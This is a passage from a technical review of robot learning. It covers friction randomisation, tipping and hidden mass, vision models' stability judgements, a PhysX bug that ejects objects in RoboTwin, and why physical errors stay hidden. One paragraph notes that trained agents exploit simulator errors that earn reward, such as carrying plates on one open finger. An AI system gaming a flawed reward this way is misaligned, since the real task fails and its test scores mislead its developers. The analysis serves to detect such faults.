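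They instead add a torque from a small neural network with random weights, which they redraw for every attempt. The torque depends on the robot's state, so it can take many forms that the simulator has no parameters for. They report that policies trained this way were more robust than those trained with ordinary randomisation, both in simulation and on a 100 kg humanoid. The method still assumes that the real error resembles one of these random torques and is no larger than the limit the developers set.

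### What a high average can hide

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) gives the usual justification for domain randomization, which is that the policy will be able to perform under the true dynamics if the sampled range covers them. This doesn't follow from the training objective, which rewards only average performance over the sampled range.

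Suppose training draws the friction coefficient of a floor uniformly between 0.2 and 1.2. A policy that always succeeds above 0.25 and always fails below it has an average success rate of 95%. In a house where the floor's coefficient is 0.22, it fails every time, even though that value is inside the training range.

Another policy might have the same average success rate but fail in 5% of attempts on every floor. A robot using it can usually recover by trying again, whereas trying again on the floor with a friction coefficient of 0.22 only repeats the failure. Training may even favour the less dependable policy. The objective would rank a policy that succeeds 94% of the time on every floor below the one that always fails on the most slippery floors.

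Some methods, including EPOpt, train only on the sampled attempts with the lowest scores. This gives more weight to the difficult part of the range, but it can reduce performance elsewhere, as it did at high friction in Treede's ball-on-plate experiments.

Developers can detect the problem by measuring success separately at each friction value. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends testing both at the expected values and at settings held out of training.

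### Wide ranges and cautious policies

Training on a wider range of friction values can make a policy slower. A car on a flat bend of radius r starts to slide if its speed exceeds √(μgr). If friction may be as much as 20% lower than expected and the policy cannot detect this, it has to take every bend about 11% more slowly to be safe.

In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between speed and staying on the track with a one-eighth-scale racing car. During training, they multiplied the friction between tyres and track by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. As the variation increased, lap times tended to rise, and the car strayed less from the track.

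The researchers also varied all the parameters of the car model together, including its mass and weight distribution. Policies trained this way were slower than those trained with varied friction alone, and they left the track more often. Czechmanowski and colleagues point out that the policy had no memory, so it couldn't infer the conditions and needed one driving style for all of them.

For their remaining experiments, the researchers chose a standard deviation of 0.02, which keeps about 95% of the friction values within 4% of the measured one. With this policy, the car's fastest lap took 5.56 seconds, compared with 5.85 for an expert human driver. The policy could train on such a narrow range because they had first fitted the simulator to 36 minutes of real driving. Its speed therefore depends on the track staying much as it was then.

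Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) write in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that randomisation has fallen out of practice because too much of it makes policies conservative. They cite another paper for the conservatism and offer no measurements of their own. The humanoid and bicycle papers from the same year all use randomisation, which is evidence against the claim that it has fallen out of practice. In simulation, the bicycle policies also performed about equally well with and without it, so randomisation does not always make policies conservative.

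### When realistic friction prevents learning

Morgenstein and colleagues argue mainly that a realistic simulator can prevent a policy from learning. Reinforcement learning starts with random actions, and a large humanoid needs stiff joint control to hold itself up. With such stiff control, random commands quickly demand more torque than the motors can produce, which makes exploration inefficient. The team therefore trains a first policy for its Apollo humanoid in a simplified simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits. A second policy then learns to reproduce the resulting movements in a more accurate simulator.

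The six-legged robot had the same difficulty with friction. When Hu and colleagues put the measured joint friction into the simulator from the start, the simulated robot learned to stand still, probably because friction absorbed most of its random early movements. When they added the friction gradually, the real robot shook so badly that it could hardly stand. Training worked when they drew the friction from a range between zero and 1.2 times the measured value. Some training attempts then had almost no friction, and in this case the wider range made learning easier.

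With grippers, by contrast, it is tempting to set friction too high. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes an earlier training system that gave the gripper's pads a coefficient of 100. At that value, two fingers can hold a 300 g mug with about 0.015 N each, so nearly any touch counts as a grasp. The developers found that this was a significant source of the sim-to-real gap, but policies trained from scratch at low pad friction didn't learn at all, so the developers settled on a coefficient of 2.

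That compromise still assumes a friction coefficient of at least 2 for every object in the gripper, because the simulator uses the larger of the two coefficients at each contact. A wet mug and a dry one therefore behave identically in the simulated gripper, and varying the mug's own coefficient below 2 would not affect training.

### Inferring friction from recent motion

A policy can avoid some of this caution if it can estimate the current conditions. Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021, has two training phases. In the first, a teacher policy learns with access to the true values of quantities such as ground friction and body mass, which a simulator can supply. An encoder compresses these values into a short list of numbers, z, and the teacher's actions depend on z.

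A second network learns to produce nearly the same numbers from recent joint positions, velocities and commands. On the real robot, a student policy uses this second network, so it needs no direct measurement of friction. If the legs respond to commands differently than they would on a firm floor, the estimate of z changes, and so do the policy's actions.

Rapid motor adaptation works only for quantities that varied in training. All three policies for the six-legged robot used it, but the one trained without static friction still fell. Its second network had never been trained on examples in which joint friction changed the motion, so it had not learned to correct for that friction.

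A policy can infer the friction coefficient from recent motion only if that motion contains evidence of it. While a foot sticks to the floor, friction supplies the sideways force the foot needs, so the motion is the same at a coefficient of 0.4 as at 0.8. If a robot's steps need a sideways force of at most a quarter of the force pressing the foot down, steady walking shows only that the coefficient is at least 0.25. The foot reveals the actual limit when it slips, and by then the robot has less time to react.

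### Acting on an uncertain estimate

An estimate from a few moments of contact is often rough. Xue, Razmjoo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Contact-rich Manipulation through Implicit Motor Adaptation*, propose that the policy should take this uncertainty into account. Their method estimates a range of parameter values and chooses the action u that maximises

Σⱼ Pⱼ A(αⱼ, x, u)

where Pⱼ is the probability of the parameter values αⱼ, x is the state, and A is the advantage, a measure of how good the action is if those values are correct.

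Suppose the friction coefficient of a 300 g mug is estimated at 0.4, but any value from 0.3 to 0.5 is equally likely. A policy that treats 0.4 as exact and squeezes as lightly as possible applies 3.7 N per finger and drops the mug half the time. If dropping the mug is much worse than squeezing harder, a policy that weights each outcome by its probability will apply closer to 4.9 N, which holds the mug over the whole range.

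Xue and colleagues tested how precise the estimate has to be in three simulated tasks: hitting an object once so that it slides to a target, pushing an object to a target, and turning an object upright between two fingers. The table gives the total reward relative to that of a policy with the exact parameter values. The columns show the width of the estimated range as a share of the full training range.

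| Task | Exact values | 5% of the range | 20% of the range | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Pushing | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Turning upright | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

A robot can push an object using a poor estimate of its mass and friction because it stays in contact and can correct the object's path. After hitting an object, the robot can no longer correct its path, so errors in mass and friction directly affect how far it travels. The three rows suggest that the precision a policy needs depends heavily on whether it can still act after the first contact.

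The researchers also prove that using the estimated range does at least as well, on average, as using a single value from it. The proof averages over that range, so its guarantee doesn't apply if the true value lies outside it. A real robot arm using the method pushed a sugar box and a bleach bottle across metal and plywood, but the paper gives no success rates for these tests.

For the hitting task, the adaptation network estimates the parameters from the paths of objects in earlier attempts. On its first attempt with an unfamiliar object, the robot therefore has to rely on the training range, unless it touches the object beforehand to measure its friction. In the example of the plate on the counter, if the policy uses a coefficient of 0.3 and the true value is 0.2, the first plate stops 8 cm too far away. If that plate stays on the counter, the robot can work out the true coefficient from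 how far it slid and release the next plate at 0.82 metres per second.

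## Assumptions that objects stay where they are put

A robot can correct an object's motion only while it is touching the object. When it lets go of a mug, it relies on the mug staying put, and when it pushes a box, it relies on the box sliding upright instead of tipping over. Both outcomes depend partly on the object's center of mass, which a camera often can't show.

### Support, containment and resistance to tipping

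An object has support if its centre of mass lies above the area enclosed by its points of contact, as the upright milk carton's does. For a chair, that area includes the empty floor between the legs. When a free-standing object is pushed over, it tips about one edge of this area (*Stable Object Placement Planning From Contact Point Robustness*, 2024).

A container's walls can keep an object inside even if it moves. A can in a basket may roll or fall over and still be in the right place, as long as the walls are solid and high enough.

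Resistance to tipping is the largest disturbance that a supported object can take without falling over. A pencil standing on its end has support, but a gripper finger that brushes it while opening will knock it over. Dropping an object also disturbs it. In a simulated test in *Grounded in Contact* (2026), a mustard bottle released from 11.6 cm landed upright. A model that predicts a single outcome predicted that the bottle would topple, while models that can represent several outcomes included both toppling and landing upright. A policy can avoid this uncertainty by lowering the bottle to the table before opening the gripper.

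### When a push tips a box

Like the milk carton in the earlier example, a box of width b that a gripper pushes slowly at height z tips before it slides if

μz > b/2.

Friction can resist a push of up to μmg. Applied at height z, a push of that size tends to turn the box about its far lower edge with a moment (turning effect) of μmgz. If the box's weight is evenly distributed, it resists with a moment of mg · b/2, where b is the width of the base in the direction of the push. Mass and gravity appear in both moments, so they cancel when the two are compared.

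A box 6 cm wide, pushed 15 cm above the table, slides if the friction coefficient μ is below 0.2 and tips if it is above 0.2.

For pushing, the danger is high friction, not low friction as in grasping and walking. A developer who trains a pushing policy only on slippery tables, thinking this is cautious, leaves out the tables on which boxes fall over. The policy could also avoid tipping the box by pushing lower. At a friction coefficient of 0.3, this box slides if pushed less than 10 cm above the table.

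*Receding-Horizon Pushing with Composable Object-Centric Policies* (2026) chooses where a robot should push an object by comparing the force that would make it slide with the force that would make it tip. The friction coefficient is the same for every push on a given object and table, so the robot can rank pushes without knowing the coefficient. It would still need the coefficient to tell whether the best push is safe.

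A fast push is different. If the box's centre of mass is at height h and the push accelerates the box at a, the box tips when

μz + (a/g)(z − h) > b/2.

Suppose the box is 20 cm tall, with its centre of mass 10 cm up. At a friction coefficient of 0.1, a slow push at a height of 15 cm makes it slide, but a push that accelerates it at more than about 2.9 metres per second squared tips it. Accelerating the box with a push below its centre of mass has the opposite effect, because z − h is then negative. *XDen-1K* (2025) reports the same pattern in demonstrations with a real robot arm, where pushes below the centre of mass favoured sliding and pushes above it could tip the object.

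### Hidden contents

The derivation assumes that the weight acts in the middle of the box. If it doesn't, b/2 has to be replaced by the distance from the centre of mass to the edge about which the box would turn.

Suppose the box weighs 300 g and someone puts a 500 g weight inside, 2 cm to the right of the middle. The centre of mass moves 1.25 cm to the right, which puts it 1.75 cm from the right edge and 4.25 cm from the left. If the box is pushed slowly at a height of 15 cm, it now tips to the right when the friction coefficient is above 0.12, but to the left only when it is above 0.28. On a table with a coefficient of 0.15, the empty box slides in both directions, while the loaded one slides to the left but falls over to the right. The loaded box can also fall off a table where it looks safe. If its middle is 1 cm inside the table's edge and the weight is on the outer side, its centre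 of mass is already 0.25 cm past the edge.

*ArtReg* (2025) tested a similar case on a real robot, with a 500 g metal cylinder hidden inside objects that weighed 200 to 400 g. The objects looked the same with and without the cylinder, but the loaded ones turned when the robot pushed them through their geometric centre. The robot could still push them to the goal because it tracked their position by sight and touch. In *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026), people demonstrated pushing a box with a movable weight inside, and they pushed in line with its centre of mass so that it wouldn't turn. A policy that receives only an image of the box's outside can't tell where the centre of mass is.

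The height of the centre of mass is just as hard to see. It determines how far a box can tilt before it falls, though not when a slow push starts to tip it. The 6 cm box can tilt by 31 degrees if its centre of mass is 5 cm up, but by only 11 degrees if it is 15 cm up. In a stack, this height depends on how the weight is divided between the objects. In *SOMA* (2026), a four-legged robot moved stacks of two cubes, which were less stable if the cubes were small or the lower one was light. With 40 cm cubes of 4 kg each, the stack's centre of mass is 40 cm up. Doubling the mass of the lower cube lowers it to 33 cm.

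### Judging stability from an image

Psychologists studied how people judge stability long before robot policies existed. Infants a few months old look longer at a precariously perched box if it doesn't fall. In 2013, Peter Battaglia and colleagues proposed that people understand such scenes by running approximate simulations in their heads. Block towers became a standard test for machines too. Adam Lerer and colleagues published photographs of real wooden towers in 2016, and the ShapeStacks benchmark introduced simulated stacks of two to six objects in 2018.

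Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *From Diagnosis to Improvement*, tested whether vision-language models could predict if the stacks in 888 ShapeStacks scenes would stay up. OpenAI's o3 was right 64% of the time and human experts 78%, while guessing would be right about half the time. All nine open models tested scored below 60%. The models tended to classify stacks that were tall or had misaligned layers as unstable, even when they were balanced. These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

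Training on towers helps, but mostly with towers that look like the ones in the training data. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 10,000 simulated images. The model judged new simulated towers correctly 94% of the time after reinforcement learning and 97% after training on correct answers. On 100 of Lerer's photographs, the two versions scored 60% and 59%. Probes could predict a tower's stability from the model's activations even before this training, but that may not mean much because, as the researchers point out, a few pixels along the middle of the simulated images are enough to tell whether the tower is stable.

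Newer models do better in some scenes. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used sets of four images. In one example, a box sticks out a little further over the edge of a desk in each image, and only the step from the second image to the third takes it past the point where it falls. Gemini 3.6 Flash changed its prediction on 61% of the steps that crossed such a boundary and on 15% of those that did not, so it was responding to the boundary and not just to any change in the image.

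A program that measured the image came close to the true boundary, and feeding its measurements into a physics engine changed only 4 of 761 predictions, so measuring the scene was evidently the hard part. In *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026), the calculation was harder than the measurement. None of 30 models reliably predicted the outcomes of scenes in which a ball sets off a chain of ramps, seesaws and dominoes. Giving them the exact geometry as text barely helped, but the leading models were right 80 to 92% of the time once the deciding calculation was written out for them. These chains require several steps and speeds that a still image can't show, whereas a single box at an edge requires one comparison.

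### Video models that miss the edge

A video world model takes a starting image and generates a video of what happens next. Some robot systems use these models to produce training data or compare possible actions. If a model shows an unsupported object staying up, the robot could act on the same false assumption.

Luo and colleagues tested 11 of these models on pairs of nearly identical images with opposite outcomes. A model passed a pair only if both of its videos showed the right outcome, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, passed 18.3% of pairs, averaged over real and simulated scenes. On the simulated scenes alone, no model passed more than 5.3% of pairs.

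A model can score below chance by making the same prediction every time. If it always shows the box falling, it gets one video in each pair right and scores zero. A video also counted as wrong if the two automatic judges disagreed about it, so even random outcomes would probably have scored below 25%. The sets of four images are better evidence. In these, the video models changed their predictions about as often on steps that made no difference as on the step that did. When the prompt stated the outcome, the best model passed on 73.7% of pairs, so it could usually show the correct outcome but could not predict it.

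In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 video models 300 starting images of robot scenes with instructions. A trained scoring model checked each generated video for six kinds of physical error and for whether it followed the instruction. All 13 models scored lowest on contact and support. Contact errors include an object rising while the gripper holds only air, and support errors include an object hovering. The three best models overall passed these two checks on 83 to 86% of videos, and the weakest model passed them on less than 9%.

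The scoring model is least reliable on contact and support. It agreed with human ratings on 69.5% of the contact checks and 65.8% of the support checks, compared with 73.7% over all seven kinds. It also gave most video models nearly the same score for both, so it may barely distinguish the two. The results are reasonable evidence that video models have trouble with contact and support in general, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

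### Building a stack that stays up

A correct judgement about stability is of little use if the robot can't place the object accurately. *IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026) includes four simulated tasks that depend on balance, such as stacking mixed shapes and resting a rod on a narrow ridge. Human raters judged plans from five vision-language models, and the share they rated correct ranged from 12% to 80%, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest. But GPT-5.5 failed every balancing attempt when it had to carry out tasks by choosing from ready-made robot actions, even when given the objects' exact positions.

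Policies that output movements directly have had similar trouble. In the simulated tests reported in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), neither π₀ nor a version of OpenVLA ever stacked one block on another. π₀ often picked the block up but placed or released it badly, so it fell.

Policies with suitable training can do much better. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* reports results for LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video along with its actions. In RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark it had trained for, LingBot-VA stacked two blocks in all 40 attempts and three blocks in 35 of 40. These results don't show that it can judge stability, because a policy that centers each block on the one below will succeed with uniform blocks but may fail with a block that has a weight hidden at one end.

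### When the simulator throws the object out

The same audit found that a policy can place an object correctly and still fail because of the simulator. In one RoboTwin episode, LingBot-VA put a can into a basket and let go. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step, while the robot was not touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

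The cause is a fixed threshold in PhysX, the physics engine that RoboTwin uses. To find the distance between two solid pieces, PhysX searches for their closest points with the help of small triangles, and it discards any triangle that it considers too thin to be reliable. With two sides of the triangle written as vectors u and v, in metres, the old rule discards it if

|u × v|² ≤ 2⁻²³, or about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷.

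A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm gives 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, so PhysX discards it even though it is valid. The search then stops early and can return the wrong points. In the can-and-basket task, PhysX typically reported an overlap of about 2 cm between pieces that were about 1.5 cm apart. PhysX removes an overlap within one step, and moving a can 21.5 mm in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

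SimuGuard is a tool for finding such episodes. It flags an object that has touched something within the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has changed its velocity in one step by at least 0.35 metres per second, of which gravity can account for only about 0.04. The object must also travel at least 4 cm within 240 milliseconds, either flying free or in violent contact with its container. SimuGuard discards the event if the object's speed was at most 1.5 times what a fall from its earlier height would produce. It applies a similar test to objects that the robot moved indirectly, such as bread in a basket that the robot shoved.

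To test whether the ejection decided the outcome, SimuGuard rebuilds the scene and repeats the robot's recorded commands, which reproduces the episode exactly. It then repeats the commands with one change. From 0.1 seconds before the ejection until 0.2 seconds after it, PhysX may separate the object from whatever it overlaps at no more than 1 metre per second.

LingBot-VA failed in 44 of 260 episodes on five tasks that involve thin-walled containers, and 40 of those failures contained an ejection or a similar false movement. The simulator did not necessarily cause all 40 failures. Only 21 of them became successes in the changed replay, while 10 of the 19 successes that contained a false movement became failures. The overall success rate rose from 83.1% to 87.3%. The replay is an imperfect test because, after an ejection, it repeats commands that the policy chose in response to a can that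 had flown away.

RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, although the script has access to the objects' true positions. The benchmark skips any starting scene in which its demonstration fails. It skipped 22 scenes in the can-and-basket task, and 16 of the failed demonstrations contained an ejection. With the speed limit, 13 of them passed.

The clearest evidence comes from a test in which the researchers repaired the engine and ran the policies again. They changed only the threshold in RoboTwin's version of PhysX, replacing it with the much smaller value used in a later version, 2⁻⁴⁶. HyVLA is a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained for the same benchmark.

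| Policy and tasks | Original engine | Repaired engine |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, five container tasks | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| HyVLA, five container tasks | 269 of 300 | 290 of 300 |
| LingBot-VA, 39 other tasks | 721 of 780 | 719 of 780 |

The false movements almost disappeared, and the success rate on the other tasks hardly changed. The repair also changed the ranking of five models. The original engine put HyVLA first, while the repaired engine ranked the models in the same order as tests on a real robot.

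The problem is much rarer in some other benchmarks. In LIBERO, which runs on MuJoCo, only 2 of 400 episodes contained a false movement. The detector is less reliable outside RoboTwin. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the events it flagged were real, so a person has to check them.

### From an error in the test to an error in the policy

The can was ejected because of an error in the test bench, not a wrong assumption in LingBot-VA or HyVLA. Both had finished training before the audit, and the can would have stayed in a real basket. The error still makes their scores misleading, because the bench counts some correct placements as failures.

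This simulation error could carry over into a policy if developers trained it in the same engine. In reinforcement learning, an ejection would lower the reward for a correct placement, so the policy might learn to avoid thin walls or to release objects in an odd way that doesn't trigger the false contact. The error could affect imitation learning less directly if developers kept only the scripted demonstrations that succeeded, because the recordings would then contain too few of the placements in which PhysX tends to eject the object. The audit didn't test either case.

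An error that makes placement too easy could do more harm, since trained agents tend to exploit whatever earns them a reward. In RoboLab, another simulated benchmark, objects sometimes stuck to an open gripper or passed through it. An automatic check flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes, and visual inspection of 20 of those confirmed the problem in 10. A policy trained in a simulator where a plate can hang from one open finger could learn to carry plates that way, and a real plate would fall.

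## Why the errors stay hidden until execution

A policy that learned in a faulty simulator to carry plates on one open finger would pass every test in that simulator. Its developers would probably discover the mistake when a real plate fell. There are four reasons to expect wrong physical assumptions to come to light this late:

1. Cameras often can't show the property that decides whether an action will work.
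2. Developers usually test a policy under the same physics they trained it in.
3. A success rate records outcomes but not the reasons for them.
4. Policies commit to whole chunks of actions, so the first evidence of an error may be the failure itself.

All four have exceptions, and the exceptions are where developers have a chance to find the error sooner.

### Properties that a camera can't show

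Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that current VLAs depend on an untested belief about how much images and text can teach a robot. They divide a VLA's work into two parts. Semantic mapping identifies the object and the goal, for instance that the thing on the table is a mug and that it belongs on the shelf. The physical action decision selects a movement that works given the mug's weight, surface and shape. In their notation, the policy is π(a | z_sem, z_phys), the probability of action a given the semantic information z_sem and the physical context z_phys. The vision-language model computes z_sem from the image and the instruction, but current designs have no component that computes z_phys. They therefore work only if

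π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem),

which Chen and colleagues call the semantic sufficiency assumption. If it holds, a policy that has identified the object and the goal would gain nothing from also knowing the object's mass or friction.

The assumption sometimes holds, as when a constant 10 N grip suits every stoneware mug. It fails for opaque milk cartons, which need different grips even though they look alike.

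Chen and colleagues also make the stronger claim that z_sem "cannot, in principle" encode z_phys, however large the model or its training data, because images and text don't show what happens when a robot applies a force.

GPT-4.1, the language model that labelled Xu's data, is a counterexample, at least for mass. It picked the heavier of two objects about 84% of the time from their names alone. Its training text includes weights that people measured and wrote down, which gives it second-hand information about the results of physical interaction.

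Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of z_phys. Chen and colleagues describe it as mass, friction and other properties "not recoverable from static image-text data". If z_phys contains only what such data can't reveal, the claim is true by definition. If it means mass and friction in general, the 84% result contradicts it.

A more useful division separates an object's typical mass from its actual mass. Let m be the mass and x everything in the image and the instruction. The variation in mass across all the objects a robot meets then splits exactly into two parts:

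Var(m) = Var(E[m | x]) + E[Var(m | x)].

A pretrained network can learn how physical properties differ between objects that look different or have different names, such as a drill and a sponge. No amount of pretraining lets it predict the differences among objects that look the same and have the same name. An empty drinks can weighs about 13 g and a full one about 350 g. If half the cans are empty and all look alike, the best single estimate is about 180 g, which is wrong by about 170 g every time.

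*PhysCaP* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of this kind. When asked to estimate the masses of five objects, a vision-language model greatly overestimated the mass of an empty can. Its estimates remained unreliable when the researchers gave it the robot's joint torque readings along with the image and the object's name. Those readings contained the necessary evidence, but the model's estimates still followed the can's appearance.

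In a simulated version of the problem, a robot had to find the one empty cup among four and put it in a basket. OpenVLA succeeded in 0% of attempts, π₀.₅ in 4% and MolmoAct2, another VLA, in 23%. Delivering a cup chosen at random would succeed 25% of the time. MolmoAct2 handled an average of 1.04 cups in its successful attempts, so it almost always delivered the first cup it picked up, and its successes were probably luck. The policies' training on ordinary LIBERO tasks had not required them to compare weights, so the low scores don't show that they could never learn the task.

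Some systems do estimate physical properties from a picture. *PhysVGGT* (2026) predicts an object's mass and the friction at each point of its surface from one photograph, then calculates the minimum grip force as mg/(2μ), the same formula as for the mug. Such a prediction may be good for a wooden stool, but it has to be the same for a full carton and an empty one that look identical. Contact supplies information that the image lacks. In *ViTacPhys* (2026), a network that learned from human demonstrations classified mass correctly 54% of the time from text alone and 81% of the time from vision and touch without text. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) uses a vision-language model for an initial estimate, then updates it through touch.

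### Tests that repeat the training physics

LIBERO uses the same volume-based masses for training and testing. Xu had to discard the objects' realistic mass labels because they were wrong in the simulation where the policies had trained. A policy that treats every milk carton as nearly weightless is therefore correct in LIBERO and will score well.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) explains why a good score under the training conditions is weak evidence of performance under other conditions. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. The procedure returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and the models may behave very differently once conditions change.

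The simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Suppose the data show a growth rate of 0.2 per day. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days fits perfectly, but so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. In the standard model, 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak with the first pair, and about 4.5% with the second. Collecting more data from the same early weeks wouldn't show which pair is right.

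D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did slightly better on ordinary images were not reliably better on pixelated ones, so the ordinary test could not be used to predict which copies would handle pixelation best. A larger classifier with more pretraining did much better on both kinds of image, but its copies still varied far more on pixelated images than on ordinary ones.

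None of these experiments involved a robot, but the same reasoning applies to robot policies. Suppose every mug in the training and test kitchens is dry and weighs 300 g. One policy always squeezes with 4 N, while another starts with 4 N and tightens its grip when the mug slips. Both score 100% in the test kitchens, and they would perform differently only on a wet mug.

Underspecification explains why the test can't distinguish the two policies, but not which one training will produce. The image classifiers behaved differently from one another, but most of the VLAs in Xu's experiments shared one fault: they lifted heavy and light objects the same way. Training several copies of a policy and checking whether they disagree would expose differences like those among the classifiers, but could miss a fault that all the copies share.

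### Not knowing which world the robot is in

Limited training causes a second problem, which *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) calls implicit partial observability. Even if the robot's sensors capture everything relevant, the robot may not have seen enough examples to interpret the readings. This has much the same effect as hiding part of the world from it.

They illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. In the training zoos the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on the map and never look through the windows. In a new zoo it may misread the map and walk into the wrong enclosure without checking the windows. Looking first would work better there if the robot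 reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, although it was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

The formal version is a decision problem in which each episode takes place in an environment drawn at random from all those that fit the training data, and the agent isn't told which one. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an agent's expected performance in this problem equals its expected performance at test time if the assumed range of environments is right. The best policy generally needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which environment the agent is in.

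Suppose cupboard doors open by pulling in 80% of kitchens and by sliding in the rest, and the two kinds look alike. A policy without memory that always makes the likelier choice will pull at a sliding door forever. If it can choose at random, it does best by trying each action with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the action is right. It then pulls two-thirds of the time and makes 0.8 failed attempts on average. A policy with memory can pull once and then slide the door if that fails, which reduces the average to 0.2.

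Ghosh and colleagues observed the endless repetition in an experiment where an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture and could keep guessing until it was right. After standard training, the agent gave the same answer every time, so if its first guess was wrong, it never finished. A version that moved on to its next-best guess scored the same in training and much better in testing.

Their analysis also explains why a policy may never learn to check an object before handling it. Nudging a carton to feel its weight is useful only when the robot doesn't know whether the carton is full or empty. Otherwise, it wastes time. A policy that trains on a few familiar cartons until it can identify each by sight has no reason to nudge them, so it loses the habit it would need with a new carton.

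### When simulated rankings match real ones

Developers often reply that a simulated test only has to rank policies correctly, not predict their exact success rates. Simulated tests sometimes do rank them correctly. After RoboTwin's physics engine was repaired, the benchmark ranked five models in the same order as tests on a real robot. Lin and colleagues report that their simulated cup results closely match their real-world trends. On real cans, their full system handled 2 objects per success, while a version without planning handled 4. In simulation, the figures were 1.44 and 2.16.

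A correct ranking is enough for choosing between policies, but it doesn't show that any of them is free of a wrong assumption. If two policies succeed 90% and 80% of the time in simulation and 60% and 50% in a real kitchen, the simulation ranks them correctly even though both success rates fall by 30 percentage points, possibly because both policies fail on wet mugs.

The ranking can also depend on an assumption built into the simulation. In the simulated cup task, a program gave Lin and colleagues' system the cup's exact mass once the robot had kept the cup lifted 3 cm for half a second. A real robot has to estimate the mass from noisy torques. The simulation therefore tested when the system chose to weigh a cup, but not how well it could weigh one. The real six-legged robot fell over when it ran the policy that had done best in the second simulator.

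### How many trials it takes to see a rare fault

Testing on real objects removes the simulator's errors, but a small test can still miss the objects that cause trouble. If a fault appears on a share p of objects and the tester draws n objects at random, the chance of missing it completely is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a policy drops 2% of the mugs in a city's kitchens because they are unusually slippery. A test with 50 mugs misses the fault with a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.36. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs

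n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3,

so 149 mugs. A robot that handles 100 different mugs a day would have an 87% chance of dropping at least one on its first day.

By the same formula, even if all 50 mugs in a test survive, up to 5.8% of mugs could still be slippery at the usual 5% significance level. If a slippery mug falls only half the time, the number of trials needed rises from 149 to 299.

These figures assume a different mug in each trial, but many robot tests reuse a few objects. Ten attempts on each of five mugs still sample only five mugs, and the chance that none is slippery is 0.90. In LIBERO, a carton that is heavier than its volume implies never appears, so the share p is zero and no number of trials there would reveal the fault.

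The calculation applies to random testing. A tester who already suspects that wet mugs are a problem needs only a wet mug.

### What a success rate leaves out

Even when a test includes the right object, counting successes may not reveal the assumption behind them. Chen and colleagues describe this difficulty at three levels.

The errors stay hidden partly because test results can be explained in several ways. A success may mean that the policy coped with the physics, that it matched the scene and instruction to a familiar movement, or that the test closely resembled the training data. Failures are ambiguous too. The RT-2 paper reports cases in which the robot approached the correct object but could not control a rolling pen or allow for a banana's centre of mass, and concludes that the model needed more robot data. That may well be right, but Chen and colleagues point out that the same failures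 would occur if semantic information were insufficient for choosing the action, and the tests could not show which explanation was correct.

Even if a policy copes with unfamiliar physics, it is still unclear where the ability came from. Developers usually call an object new if it is missing from the robot demonstrations, but the vision-language model may have seen it in thousands of pretraining images. Chen and colleagues call this a problem of source.

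A vision-language model may be able to recognise that an instruction is impossible, for example because the object is too heavy for the arm. If training on robot data destroys the representations this ability depends on, the benchmark success rate stays the same, because almost all benchmark tasks are ones the robot can do.

Ordinary benchmark scores aren't enough to verify physical reasoning in VLAs, but Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that no current evaluation method is. They propose keeping the instruction and the type of object fixed while changing the physics, or asking for something like "the heavier cup", which a robot can't pick out by sight. Xu's heavier containers and Lin and colleagues' hidden empty cup are similar tests, and both give informative results.

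A success rate also doesn't show how the robot reached the goal. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) compared the movements of VLAs in successful LIBERO attempts before and after seven kinds of change, including a different camera angle, different lighting and sensor noise. In one example, π₀.₅ dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate, and the attempt still counted as a success.

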